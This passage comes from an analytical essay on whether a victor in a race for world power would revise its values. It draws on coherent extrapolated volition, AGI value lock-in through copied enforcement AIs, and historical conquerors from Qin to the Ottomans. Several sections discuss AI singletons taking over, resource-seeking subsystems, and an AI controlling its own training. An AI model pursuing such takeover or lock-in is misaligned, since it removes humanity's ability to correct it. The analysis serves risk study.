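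Hanson objects that many small changes add up within decades to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take a much more intrusive world government than preventing a few catastrophes would. People would get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal, and if a small group could veto an end to the reflection, it might go on forever. A victor could answer part of this objection by allowing changes that are difficult but possible to undo, and by setting an end date in advance. But nobody could make the victor respect the date, and the stability MacAskill wants would give whoever ran the reflection many of the powers a tyrant needs.

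### Coherent extrapolated volition

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed giving the question to a superintelligent machine. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Handing Fred box A would not help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts, and he wants the machine to work out the volition of humanity in the same way. It would estimate what people would want if four things were true:

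- They knew more.
- They thought faster, and so had considered more arguments.
- They were more like the people they wish they were. If Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the killing is not part of his volition.
- They had "grown up farther together", influencing one another as people in a society do.

The machine would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. A strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a confused preference held by 60 per cent, so agreement would not be a majority vote. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

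If this proposal worked, it would be a good answer to the objection from the race, because the victor would need only enough goodwill to start the process, not good values. Its own wishes would then count as one set among billions. Arbital's guide to the idea, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, compares the victor to ancient Greeks with a superintelligence, who might have told it to bring about glorious deaths in battle. If they had instead asked it what people would want with more knowledge and reflection, they could have avoided imposing their mistakes on everyone who came later.

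Arbital considers the process too hard for a first attempt at a superhuman machine and recommends starting with an AI that does one limited task to remove the immediate danger. The winner would then hold unchallenged power until the second machine was built. Arbital suggests that people agree on the second step beforehand and set up checks or binding commitments, so that whoever is in charge later still carries it out. They would have to agree before the race ended, when contenders have the least time to negotiate.

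The victor would also have to count its defeated rivals' wishes equally with its own, which would be especially hard for a contender with high enmity. It would also have to give up any veto over the results. Arbital acknowledges that if the builders check the results before acting on them, they will again be tempted to take over the future themselves. If they don't check, a mistake in the procedure could become permanent.

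A human ruler who announced, without the machine, what people would want if they knew better would be even worse. Yudkowsky says that humans should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests.

A well-intentioned plan to share power can also fail because of its details. Bostrom once proposed settling moral disagreements through a kind of parliament, in which bargaining starts from a lottery that gives every participant a chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in this starting point, which Arbital describes. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want everyone else to live in a hell that is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than an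 empty universe. They would accept almost any deal to avoid the lottery, so the 1 per cent could demand nearly everything.

### Why a victor would guard its present values

An agent must use its present values to decide whether to let those values change. Suppose that a victor cares only about its nation's glory. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is pursuing this the wrong way, and that open debate would correct the mistake and give it a fifth more of what it wants. The expected gain from debate is therefore 6 per cent. But if it also sees a 10 per cent chance that debate would lead it to care about something else, and counts that as losing everything, the expected loss is 10 per cent. It would do better to ban the debate and hire advisers who discuss only methods.

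A secure winner has more reason to revise its values if it is unsure what matters or wishes it were better. Yudkowsky points out that people want things they don't want to want. Someone who is vengeful and ashamed of it has a reason, by their present values, to welcome a change. A winner with mixed and conflicting values is therefore easier to reform than one with a single consistent goal.

People in power also have respectable reasons to resist change. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill observes that staying in power helps protect whatever one values. Democrats and fascists alike may think it reckless to leave the future open, because the other side could take over.

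MacAskill also expects that people will one day be able to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot might choose to be unshakeably certain of their faith, and someone else might choose to want to obey a teacher and to want to keep that desire. Such editing would be easiest for uploads and other digital minds, but advances in neuroscience might make it possible for biological people too.

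### How AI could preserve values

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could preserve almost any set of values for millions of years and plausibly trillions. MacAskill sets out their method for a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent:

1. It builds an AI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
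2. It gives that AI the means of enforcement, for instance by making every military and police robot obey the constitution and stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places.
4. As the working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's AI systems would obey it.

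Extra copies greatly reduce the risk of permanent corruption. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and an annual majority vote among the copies repairs the damaged ones. A single copy has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Five copies fail only if at least three are corrupted in the same year, which has a chance of about 1 in 100 million, so they have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

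This assumes that copies go wrong independently. If the original misunderstood the constitution, every copy would too. The first step also assumes that the victor knows how to give an AI the goal it intends, and a victor that rushed its safety work might not.

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the world is locked in once uncertainty about its long-run outcome has fallen sharply. Under Riedel's narrower definition, quoted in *What is lock in*, an AI singleton has locked in its values if they don't change over time. MacAskill finds the ordinary sense of the term, a state that nobody can leave, too narrow because it leaves out rulers who could change course but never will. Premise 4 would be true whether the rulers couldn't change course or could but never would.

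In the past, rulers died and their heirs thought differently. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. A future regime might also design its citizens to support it, and would then have no need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, if parents or governments could choose the next generation's values, they might end a source of moral progress, since new generations often correct their elders.

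A ruler would not need all these tools at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure 40 more. If the chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, the chance of never losing power is about 81 per cent. If it stayed at 10 per cent, the ruler would have only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods and a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving fifty. Anyone who wants to correct a victor from outside therefore has to do it early, while the risk of losing power is still large enough to influence the victor.

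MacAskill thinks permanent dictatorship is not certain, since a dictator might reflect at length or give up power. He expects the variance in the value of the future, roughly how much better or worse it might still turn out, to fall by about a third this century, mostly through routes other than human extinction. He thinks a change of values is less likely under a dictator than in an open society, because moral progress often depends on having to justify one's views to opponents, which a dictator never has to do.

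### Rivalry inside a singleton

Bostrom notes that a bad singleton would lack, among other things, rivals that could overtake it and freer countries that its reformers could imitate. As a partial remedy, he suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies and regions within it, which could try different ways of living so that people could compare the results. But a victor that loved control would not want such examples. And if regions could gain power at one another's expense, this variety would bring back the selection that the singleton was supposed to end. The singleton would have to let regions copy one another's successes without letting any of them take over the rest.

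Selection also continues among the singleton's own officials and machines. Officials rise by pleasing whoever promotes them, and a department that exaggerates threats may get a larger budget. Even if the founder was kind, the successor may be whoever was best at intrigue.

The same can happen more slowly among AI subsystems. Suppose 1 per cent of a singleton's subsystems tend to acquire extra resources, so their combined size grows 1 per cent faster each month than that of the others. After 50 years they make up about 80 per cent of the total. If the singleton restores all its subsystems from the originals every year, their share never rises much above 1.1 per cent.

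Regular restoration would therefore solve the problem of internal selection, but it would also erase anything the subsystems had learned about what is worth doing. A singleton that hoped to revise its values would need to tell whether a change came from better reasons or from internal rivalry. Arbital offers three signs that a change in moral beliefs comes from better reasons: it follows learning new facts, hearing more arguments or understanding oneself better. These signs are hard to apply when the officials who judge the arguments are also competing for promotion.

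### What power does to people

Holding power might also change a human victor. Much of the laboratory evidence for this is weak. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to recall a time when they had power over someone or when someone had power over them. The students then drew a capital E on their foreheads. A third of those who recalled having power drew it so that it read correctly to themselves and backwards to others, compared with 12 per cent of the rest. This suggested that power makes people worse at seeing other points of view. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test with about 3,000 people and found essentially no effect.

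Another well-known result failed to replicate. In a 2010 study of 42 people, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported that those who held expansive postures differed afterwards from those who held cramped ones in their hormones and their willingness to gamble. Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested this with 200 people in 2015. Those in expansive postures said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and behaviour did not change.

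Better evidence comes from experiments that give people real control over money. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders divide payments between themselves and their followers, and some options gave the leader more but reduced the group's total. In the first study, with 478 people, leaders chose these options more when they had more followers and more options to choose from. In the second, with 240 people, those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. Both studies came from one team, and the stakes were small.

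Findings like these could mean that power corrupts, as people often say, or that it reveals what people already wanted. Random assignment rules out the possibility that selfish people sought the power, but it can't settle which explanation is right. Someone who would always have taken the money can do so only after getting control of it, so existing selfishness looks like a change. A better test would take the power away again and look for signs that people's wishes had changed, not only their opportunities.

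The existing evidence is mixed. In the second Bendahan study, honest leaders behaved worse over time, which suggests that power changed them. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found a different pattern in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). Feeling powerful went with less selfishness among people who saw being moral as central to who they were, and with more selfishness among people who did not. This fits the view that power brings out the character people already have.

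People also differ before they get any power. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. Many took this as proof that the role made the guards cruel, but the guards may have been unusual from the start. In a 2007 study, Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland advertised for volunteers for "a psychological study of prison life" and ran a second advertisement that didn't mention prison. Those who answered the first scored higher on aggressiveness, narcissism and the wish to dominate, and lower on empathy and altruism.

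If power only reveals character, a singleton's behavior depends on who wins the race, and premise 3 matters most. If power changes people, a decent winner could become ruthless even if the race did not select for ruthlessness. The same risk would apply to a leader who gained power by consent, because the change would come from holding power rather than from competing for it.

### Which flaws a victor could correct

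A flaw is easiest to correct when it interferes with what the winner wants, and hardest when it is part of what the winner wants or when every remedy requires something the winner refuses to give.

| Flaw left by the race | Would the victor want to correct it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken beliefs, including overconfidence | Yes, since errors frustrate its aims | A record of success, and advisers who are afraid to speak |
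| Habits of secrecy | Yes, once no rival can steal its plans | Officials who gain influence by controlling information |
| Hostility to former rivals | Perhaps, since they are no longer a threat | Fear of revenge if they regain power |
| Indifference to others | No | Nothing the victor wants would improve |
| Love of control | No | Every remedy means giving some control away |

Secrecy is the least certain case. It makes sense in a race, but a secure winner that stays secretive misses criticism that could improve its plans. Secrecy also hides the evidence of this harm, so the winner may never learn that it should stop. Opening a few subjects to outside critics would be an easy first test.

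Indifference to others is less dangerous than love of control. An indifferent victor won't look for ways to help people, but it may agree to help if someone asks and helping takes few resources. It might also let others govern themselves, because it gains nothing by stopping them. A victor that enjoys control loses something each time it consults, delegates or accepts a limit. It also silences critics, which makes its other flaws harder to correct.

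Fred's case gives a rough way to tell which kind of flaw a victor has. Fred would be glad to learn that the diamond is in box B, and a mistaken victor would likewise welcome criticism once it understood it. An indifferent or domineering victor could fully understand the criticism and remain unmoved. Yudkowsky's third condition, that people should be more like the people they wish they were, helps only those who wish to be kinder or less controlling.

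### A person, an institution or an AI system as victor

Of the possible winners, a person is the most likely to have the mixed feelings that make revision attractive, and can fall in love, grow old, or be moved by a book or a child. Until now, death has also limited how long a ruler's faults could last, but self-editing and longer lives might remove that limit just when the winner's faults matter most. A person also has no built-in procedure for hearing objections, and MacAskill thinks the people likely to become global dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

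An institution can build revision into its procedures, through fixed terms of office, elections, published records and amendments, so that change doesn't depend on its leaders wanting it. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may already have shaped the very long-term future, because their liberal values have persisted in modified but recognisable form for over 250 years. Much of that modification came from later judges who read the founders' words in new ways. An AI that enforced the original meaning would stop this, even if it left the formal amendment procedure in place. Internal selection is also hardest to prevent in an institution, which can't restore its officials from stored originals.

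An AI system could be either the hardest winner to revise or the easiest. Copying and checking would protect a fixed goal from drift, and a machine with one consistent goal has no conflicting motives for an argument to appeal to. OpenAI researchers restored a misaligned model's good conduct with a few hundred examples, but they controlled its training, and an AI that had taken over the world would control its own. A machine built to follow people's extrapolated wishes could be easier to revise, because Yudkowsky's definition allows the process to rewrite or replace itself if people would want that. Its makers would have to get this design right before switching it on, and developers in a close race have the least time to do so.

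## What conquerors and their states did after victory

Nobody has conquered the whole world, but several rulers have beaten every rival within their reach. What they did next is evidence about premise 4, because it shows how secure winners used their freedom. This evidence is easy to misuse, since one can cite Ashoka to show that conquerors soften or Stalin to show the opposite.

### How to choose the cases

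A fair sample selects rulers because they won by force, regardless of what they did afterwards. Levitsky and Way (2022) built such a sample for revolutions in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*. They began with all 355 autocracies since 1900 and kept those in which a mass movement from outside the state violently overthrew the old regime and then tried to remake society. They also checked 219 autocratic leaders who ruled for less than a year, because a data set that counts regimes by calendar year can miss a government that collapses within months. This added two cases, Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, for a total of twenty.

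The five cases below are among the best-known conquests in Eurasian history, not a complete set like that one. One of the conquering states collapsed within fifteen years. Empires that failed faster left fewer records, and victors or their officials wrote much of what survives.

After victory, a founder may rule more gently, heirs who never fought a war may rule differently from the founder, or institutions may restrain whoever is in charge. Premise 4 concerns a victor that might never die, so the founder's own conduct is the most relevant evidence. Gentler rule by heirs counts against the premise only if a singleton would have something like heirs.

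### Qin and its Han successor

Between 230 and 221 BC, the state of Qin conquered the six other large Chinese states, and its king took the title of First Emperor. No comparable power remained within his reach. He put appointed officials in charge of 36 provinces and gave the country one script and one set of weights and measures. In 213 BC he ordered the burning of many books. Sima Qian, who wrote his history of China about a century later, says that the emperor moved 120,000 rich families to the capital, put 700,000 convicts to work on a palace and his own tomb, and had some 460 scholars killed. The emperor also kept fighting against nomads in the north and other peoples in the south.

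The First Emperor of Qin died in 210 BC. By Sima Qian's account, two officials forged an order for his eldest son to kill himself, and the younger son they put on the throne killed his brothers and sisters. Revolt broke out in 209 BC, and the last Qin ruler surrendered in 206 BC.

Sima Qian worked for the Han, the dynasty that replaced Qin, and later finds cast doubt on parts of his story. He says the revolt began when rain delayed a group of conscripts, who then faced execution for being late. Under Qin statutes that archaeologists found in an official's tomb in 1975, late labourers faced a fine at most and heavy rain cancelled the call-up, though the rule may not have covered soldiers. In a bamboo manuscript now at Peking University, the First Emperor himself chooses the younger son as his heir. Qin was harsh, but probably less so than Han writers claimed.

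Liu Bang, the rebel who founded the Han dynasty, had promised the people around the Qin capital that he would keep only three laws, against killing, injury and theft. But the Han kept much of Qin law, and a legal manuscript from about 186 BC still prescribes mutilation. Liu Bang also turned on the generals who had helped him win and whom he had made kings. When he died in 195 BC, only one king from outside his family was left.

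Relief came a generation later. The land tax fell from a fifteenth of the harvest to a thirtieth by 156 BC, and in 167 BC Emperor Wen replaced mutilation with flogging, although the floggings killed many people. Then Emperor Wu, who ruled from 141 to 87 BC, fought the northern nomads for decades and paid for the wars partly with state monopolies on salt and iron.

China's First Emperor ruled for eleven years without a serious rival, and he did not soften. His death ended his rule and a revolt then ended his dynasty, but a singleton might face neither death nor revolt.

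### Ashoka after Kalinga

Ashoka already ruled most of the Indian subcontinent when he conquered Kalinga, on its east coast, in about 260 BC. In an inscription known as the thirteenth rock edict, he says that the war killed 100,000 people, that his forces deported 150,000, and that many times more died afterwards. He expresses remorse and says that the best conquest is by *dharma*, roughly moral teaching. Other edicts describe medical care for people and animals, and trees and wells along the roads. No source records another major conquest in the nearly thirty years he had left to rule.

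Ashoka is the favourite example of a conqueror who changed, but almost all the good evidence for the change comes from Ashoka himself. He kept Kalinga, and in the edict that expresses his remorse he also warned the forest peoples that he could still punish them. He left that edict out of the set he put up in Kalinga. There he told his officials that all people were his children and that they must not imprison anyone without good cause. He kept the death penalty but gave condemned prisoners three days' respite.

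Later Buddhist writers sharpened the contrast between Ashoka before and after his conversion. In one tradition, he killed 99 of his brothers before converting, although his own edicts mention his brothers' households. But in another, he ordered the deaths of 18,000 followers of a rival sect after converting. Both are religious stories written centuries after his reign.

On a cautious reading, Ashoka, a secure ruler, stopped attacking his neighbours and told his officials to behave better. That is still more than premise 4 allows for, if his regret was sincere. But he inherited his empire from his father and grandfather, so he had faced less selection in war than they had. Nobody can say how long the policy would have lasted, because the dynasty fell about fifty years after his death.

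### Augustus after the civil wars

In 43 BC, the future emperor Augustus and two allies published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. The historian Appian puts the number at about 300 senators and 2,000 members of the next rank. After defeating Mark Antony, his last rival, Augustus had Julius Caesar's teenage son killed in 30 BC.

Octavian's conduct then changed a good deal. He cut the army from about 60 legions to 28, pardoned many former opponents, and in 27 BC formally gave power back to the Senate, though he kept command of most of the troops. The change is clearest in how he got land for his soldiers. In 41 BC he had seized it from Italian towns, but in 30 and 14 BC, according to his own account of his reign, he bought it for a total of about 860 million sesterces.

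This fits the reply to premise 3, that people can use ruthlessness as a means and drop it after winning. The philosopher Seneca, advising the emperor Nero some eighty years later, said of Augustus that he would not call tired cruelty mercy. Augustus also had strong reasons to look mild, because senators had murdered Julius Caesar for behaving too much like a king and Augustus discovered several plots against himself. He did not become milder outside the empire, and his armies fought in Spain, the Alps, the Balkans and Germany.

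Augustus left no settled rule for choosing an emperor, and his successors included both Nero and Marcus Aurelius. Joseph Saleh, an engineer who applied the statistics of machine failure to Roman rulers, counted 69 emperors of the unified empire up to AD 395, of whom 43 died violently. Augustus had softened, but under the system he founded, contests for the throne still rewarded whoever could win over the army.

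### The Mongols and Olson's stationary bandit

The armies of Genghis Khan and his heirs killed enormous numbers of people, including in Central Asia around 1220 and in Baghdad in 1258. In about 1230, according to the official Chinese history of the Mongol dynasty, an adviser told Genghis's son Ögedei that the Chinese were useless and that he should turn their land into pasture. Yelü Chucai, another adviser, replied that taxes on northern China could bring in 500,000 ounces of silver, 80,000 rolls of silk and 400,000 measures of grain a year. Ögedei let him try, and he succeeded in collecting the taxes.

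The economist Mancur Olson explained this kind of restraint in a 1993 article, *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*. He had read about Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but also fought off other bandits. Most of Feng's subjects apparently wanted him to stay. Olson distinguished a *roving bandit*, who takes everything and moves on, from a *stationary bandit*, who takes from the same people each year and so gains by leaving them enough to go on working.

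Suppose that a tax rate of t reduces output from 1 to 1 − t, because people work less when they keep less. The ruler collects t(1 − t), which is greatest when t is 50 per cent. Since he then takes half of any extra output, he will pay for a road or a canal if it adds at least twice its cost to output. A ruler who cared about everyone would tax less and build more.

Whether a ruler seizes his subjects' property or taxes them also depends on how secure he is. Suppose that the property is worth 100 to him if he seizes it now, after which his subjects produce nothing, and that he could instead collect 10 a year in tax. If he has a 20 per cent chance of losing power each year, he can expect to collect only 50 in tax, so he does better to seize the property. If the chance is 5 per cent, he can expect 200 and does better to tax. By this reasoning, a singleton, which expects to rule indefinitely,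 should be more restrained than any other ruler in taxing its subjects.

The Mongols were slow to learn that robbing their subjects would ruin their own revenue, and they sometimes forgot it. Near the end of his reign, Ögedei overruled his adviser Yelü Chucai and sold the right to collect taxes to a merchant who promised to double the amount. Ghazan, who ruled Iran from 1295 to 1304, fixed the tax rates and had them publicly displayed. According to his minister Rashid al-Din, Ghazan told his commanders that he was not defending the Persian peasants and would gladly join in robbing them if there were any advantage in it, but that the army would then have nothing to eat. A later finance official put Iran's revenue at about 17 million dinars before the reforms and 21 million after.

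Ghazan had also converted to Islam, the religion of most of his subjects, but he did so while he was fighting a cousin for the throne and needed Muslim support. The rivalry helped bring Ghazan, the victor, closer to the people his family had conquered. Two years later, he executed the general who had persuaded him to convert.

### Subjects the ruler has no use for

By Olson's argument, a ruler has reason to spare people only as long as they are worth more to him alive and working than the land and resources they use. Yelü Chucai won his case because the taxes he projected were worth more than the pasture. If they had been worth less, the same calculation would have favoured clearing the land of its people.

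A far stronger victor can destroy people who have given it trouble and whom it can replace, as the Qing dynasty of China did to the Dzungars, a nomadic people who ruled what is now northern Xinjiang. The Qing conquered them in 1755 after decades of war. When some of them rebelled, the Qianlong emperor ordered his generals to wipe them out. The nineteenth-century historian Wei Yuan estimated that smallpox killed about 40 per cent of the Dzungars, Qing troops killed 30 per cent, and 20 per cent fled. The government then brought in farmers, who could feed a garrison.

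This gap would matter more for a singleton than for past empires, which nearly always needed peasants. A victor whose machines did all the work could lose every human taxpayer without losing any output. By Olson's reasoning, it would then have no motive to keep people alive or treat them well, and anything it did for them would have to come from its terminal values.

Mass killing also has causes unrelated to revenue. Van der Maat reports in *Genocidal Consolidation* that in roughly 40 per cent of episodes of mass violence, including those in Rwanda and Cambodia, the victims lived in areas that the killers' side securely controlled. The usual explanation for mass killing, fighting guerrillas, does not account for these cases. Van der Maat argues that leaders used the violence to strengthen their position against rivals within the elite. The leaders of a singleton with no foreign enemies could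 still have this motive.

### Ottoman fratricide and rules of succession

The Mongols divided their conquests among relatives, who then fought each other. In China alone, eight men held the throne between 1307 and 1333. The Ottoman sultans kept their empire whole by killing rival heirs, though several sons of one sultan fought an eleven-year civil war after a defeat in 1402. A late fifteenth-century law code attributed to Mehmed II permits whichever son becomes sultan to kill his brothers for the sake of order. Selim I forced out his father in 1512 and killed his brothers and several nephews. Murad III killed five brothers in 1574, and Mehmed III killed nineteen in 1595.

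Until the late sixteenth century, Ottoman princes governed provinces and built up their own followings, so a sultan's sons often had to fight or outmanoeuvre one another. This is about as close as history comes to selection repeated in every generation. It need not have made each sultan more ruthless than the last, because sons differ from their fathers.

Suppose ordinary people average 0 on a scale of ruthlessness, each winner scores one point above the average of his brothers, and sons on average keep a quarter of their father's score. The first winner scores 1, his sons average 0.25, and the next winner scores 1.25. Later winners level off at about 1.33. If each winner instead passed on his whole score, as a copied AI system might, and each new set of contenders still varied as much, scores would keep rising by one point per round.

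The practice lapsed largely by accident. Ahmed I became sultan in 1603 at thirteen, with no children and only one surviving brother. Killing that brother would have left the dynasty one death from extinction. When Ahmed died in 1617, his brother succeeded him. Later sultans mostly confined their male relatives to the palace, and the throne usually passed to the oldest of them. Killings became rare, though Murad IV had three brothers killed in the 1630s.

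The contest for power moved to soldiers and palace factions. Of the sixteen Ottoman reigns that began between 1617 and 1807, nine ended in deposition, mostly by these groups. Rulers who had spent their lives in confinement were poorly prepared, and others often governed for them. The change in the rules altered who could win power and how, without requiring sultans of better character.

European monarchies found a more stable solution in primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) describe a dilemma that every autocrat faces. If he has no successor, powerful people have little reason to stay loyal, since he can't reward them after his death. If he appoints one, the successor has the means and a motive to overthrow him. An eldest son is usually young enough to wait for the throne. Their paper, *Delivering Stability*, compared 961 monarchs in 42 European states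 between 1000 and 1800 and found far fewer depositions under primogeniture.

Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* reports similar results for 27 monarchies, with fewer civil wars at successions, fewer coups and longer reigns. Electing kings or passing the crown to a brother produced adult rulers readier for battle, but states that used these rules mostly switched or lost out. Killing one's relatives may also have been a poor way to stay safe, since Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues found in *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (2021) that monarchs with more relatives in the same 27 monarchies were less likely to lose their thrones. Male relatives mainly protected them against outsiders, while female relatives also reduced the danger from within the family.

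All this concerns how long rulers and dynasties last, and a good succession rule helps a bad dynasty as much as a good one. For a singleton, a fixed succession rule would reduce selection inside the government, which matters if the government is decent to begin with. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes the death of a monarch as a time of danger that ended only when a new one was secure. Policy was also most likely to change at these times.

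### Leaders who came to power by force

Famous conquerors are a small and unusual group, so larger sets of modern leaders are a useful check. Horowitz and Stam (2014), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, collected the backgrounds of more than 2,500 heads of state from 1875 to 2004. They found that former rebels and people who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were the most likely to start a militarised dispute, in which a state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

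In a draft of their study, Horowitz and Stam estimated that former rebels had about a 17 per cent chance of starting a dispute in a given year, compared with about 11 per cent for other leaders. The figure was 18 per cent for leaders with military service but no combat, and 24 per cent for those who had both this background and rebel experience. The difference for rebels persisted when Horowitz and Stam controlled for recent civil wars, revolutions and irregular routes to power.

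Winning had a less consistent effect. Former rebels who had won their earlier wars were over 50 per cent more likely than others to start a full-scale war. In the raw figures, though, former rebels who had lost started lesser disputes in 36 per cent of their years in office, compared with 24 per cent for those who had won. That difference in disputes did not hold up after adjustment for other factors. Perhaps people who take up arms are already unusually willing to use force, and success teaches some of them to try it on a larger scale.

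Institutions influenced which veterans became leaders. Combat experience made leaders more likely to start disputes in strongly autocratic states, but not across states in general. Horowitz and Stam note that the American general who became president after the Second World War was Dwight Eisenhower, not his more aggressive colleagues Curtis LeMay and Douglas MacArthur. A contest among states can reward aggressive generals without putting one in power afterwards.

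Previous research found that revolutions tend to bring especially aggressive leaders to power. Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, add that revolutions often produce regimes in which no institution can constrain or punish the leader. These revolutions are significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than those that end in other forms of government. A leader's character therefore matters more when one person holds power.

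It is hard to separate the effects of a leader's values from those of the upheaval that brought the leader to power. Colgan and Lucas (2017), in *Revolutionary Pathways*, tried to do this by comparing the short-term effects of the revolution with the long-term effects of the leader. The revolution slowed economic growth for a while. The leader had a much longer-lasting effect on how likely the country was to face sanctions, and both changed its alliances. This is some evidence that whatever revolutionary leaders bring with them outlasts the struggle.

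*Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Kim 2018) used data from 1955 to 2004 and found that revolutionary leaders were more likely than others to begin a genocide or a mass killing of political opponents. Kim's explanation combines traits that a violent contest might select for, such as tolerance of risk and a belief that violence works, with strong ideological commitment and the disciplined organisations that these leaders built to win. Such an organisation can survive its founder, so the founder's death may not bring milder rule.

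Levitsky and Way found that about 71 per cent of revolutionary regimes survived for thirty years or more, against 19 per cent of other autocracies. If the risk of collapse were the same every year, these figures would mean a yearly risk of about 1.1 per cent for revolutionary regimes and 5.4 per cent for the rest. Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues published an earlier version of the analysis in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020), to which the journal later attached a correction.

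Levitsky and Way attribute the durability of revolutionary regimes to the wars that radical governments provoke, which leave the survivors with a united leadership, a loyal army and police, and no organised rivals at home. In Democracy Paradox's *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), Way says that the recklessness of Lenin, Stalin and Mao in making enemies ended up strengthening their regimes. But the radical governments of Hungary in 1919 and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge lasted less than five years because they provoked enemies who destroyed them. More accommodating revolutionaries, as in Bolivia and Nicaragua, avoided that fate but built weaker regimes.

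In the race models, disasters removed many reckless winners. Among the historical regimes, defeat also removed some of the most reckless, but those that survived were especially hard to dislodge. This pattern comes from only twenty cases, nearly all of them left-wing, so it gives at most weak support to the worry that ruthless behaviour in winning power can help to make a regime permanent.

### Without neighbours, revolt or death

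In all these cases, the victor's neighbours could still invade, its subjects could revolt, and its ruler would die. Those pressures may have caused much of the softening, in which case a singleton that did not face them might not soften as much.

| What softened or ended harsh rule | Where it operated | Would it affect a singleton? |
|---|---|---|
| Need for people's work and taxes | Mongol Iran and China | Only while the victor needs human labour |
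| Fear of assassination or revolt | Augustus, probably the early Han | Less, and perhaps not at all |
| Overthrow | Qin | Probably not |
| Death and new rulers | Han, Mongol Iran | Only if the victor can die or lose office |
| End of the war that seemed to require harshness | Augustus, perhaps Ashoka | Yes |
| Regret | Ashoka, if he was sincere | Only if the victor is capable of it |

The conqueror himself softened in only two of the five cases, and both men wrote much of the evidence for it. In the other three, softening came only with new rulers, which in Iran took more than seventy years after the first Mongol invasion. A singleton that avoided lock-in might still change through its successors, but one run by an immortal ruler or a fixed AI would have no successors.

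But threats also cause cruelty, so removing them should help. *How do external territorial threats affect mass killing?* (Hong and Kim, 2019) summarises research that treats mass killing mainly as a response to threats such as war and revolution. Augustus behaved best once nobody could challenge him militarily, and Emperor Wu's harsher policies followed from his wars. A victor that was ruthless out of fear might also improve once the threats are gone, though Qin shows that this doesn't always happen.

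*Tenure and International Conflict*, a study of all leaders between 1919 and 1992, finds that leaders at greater risk of losing office are less likely to start an international crisis. Security may therefore make a ruler gentler towards taxpayers but more aggressive towards other states. A singleton has no foreign states to attack, but it may have subjects who matter as little to it as foreigners do to a ruler.

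A human victor might become less aggressive with age. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* studies more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002 and finds that older leaders are generally more likely to start and escalate disputes. In personalist regimes, where one person dominates, the risk falls with age relative to other regimes. A world dictator would presumably fit the personalist pattern. But the leaders studied had ordinary lifespans, so the result is weak evidence about someone whom medicine or copying keeps alive for centuries.

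Outside pressure has also blocked the good aims of some victors. *The Limits of Modern Revolutions* attributes many revolutionaries' failure to carry out their social programmes to constraints at home and abroad. A victor without those constraints could do more of what it originally wanted, whether that was land reform or extermination. A singleton would therefore probably depend more on its founder's terminal values than past cases suggest.

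Whether a victor shares power also depends on which threats remain. In Smith (2022), rulers who mainly fear a popular revolt share power more widely, while those who mainly fear a coup shrink the group they depend on. Surveillance and robot police could make revolt almost hopeless long before they made the ruler's own officials trustworthy. During that period, a new singleton would have much more reason to shrink the group it depends on than to expand it, even if its founder had meant to share power after the victory.

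## Whether broad coalitions win, and what winning selects in them

Few conquerors win alone. Liu Bang needed the generals he later turned on, and Augustus began as one of three allies. If contenders need allies to win, the race may favour behaviour that attracts them, such as keeping promises and sharing the gains. Ruthless behaviour would then be a handicap, and premise 2 would be false.

### What allies add

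Allies add to a coalition's resources. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by MacAskill, lists what the United States would gain by building AGI with other democracies. Partners would share the cost, which on current trends would reach $1 trillion for the largest training run by the end of the decade. They would supply researchers who might otherwise refuse to help one country dominate the world. They would also include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips.

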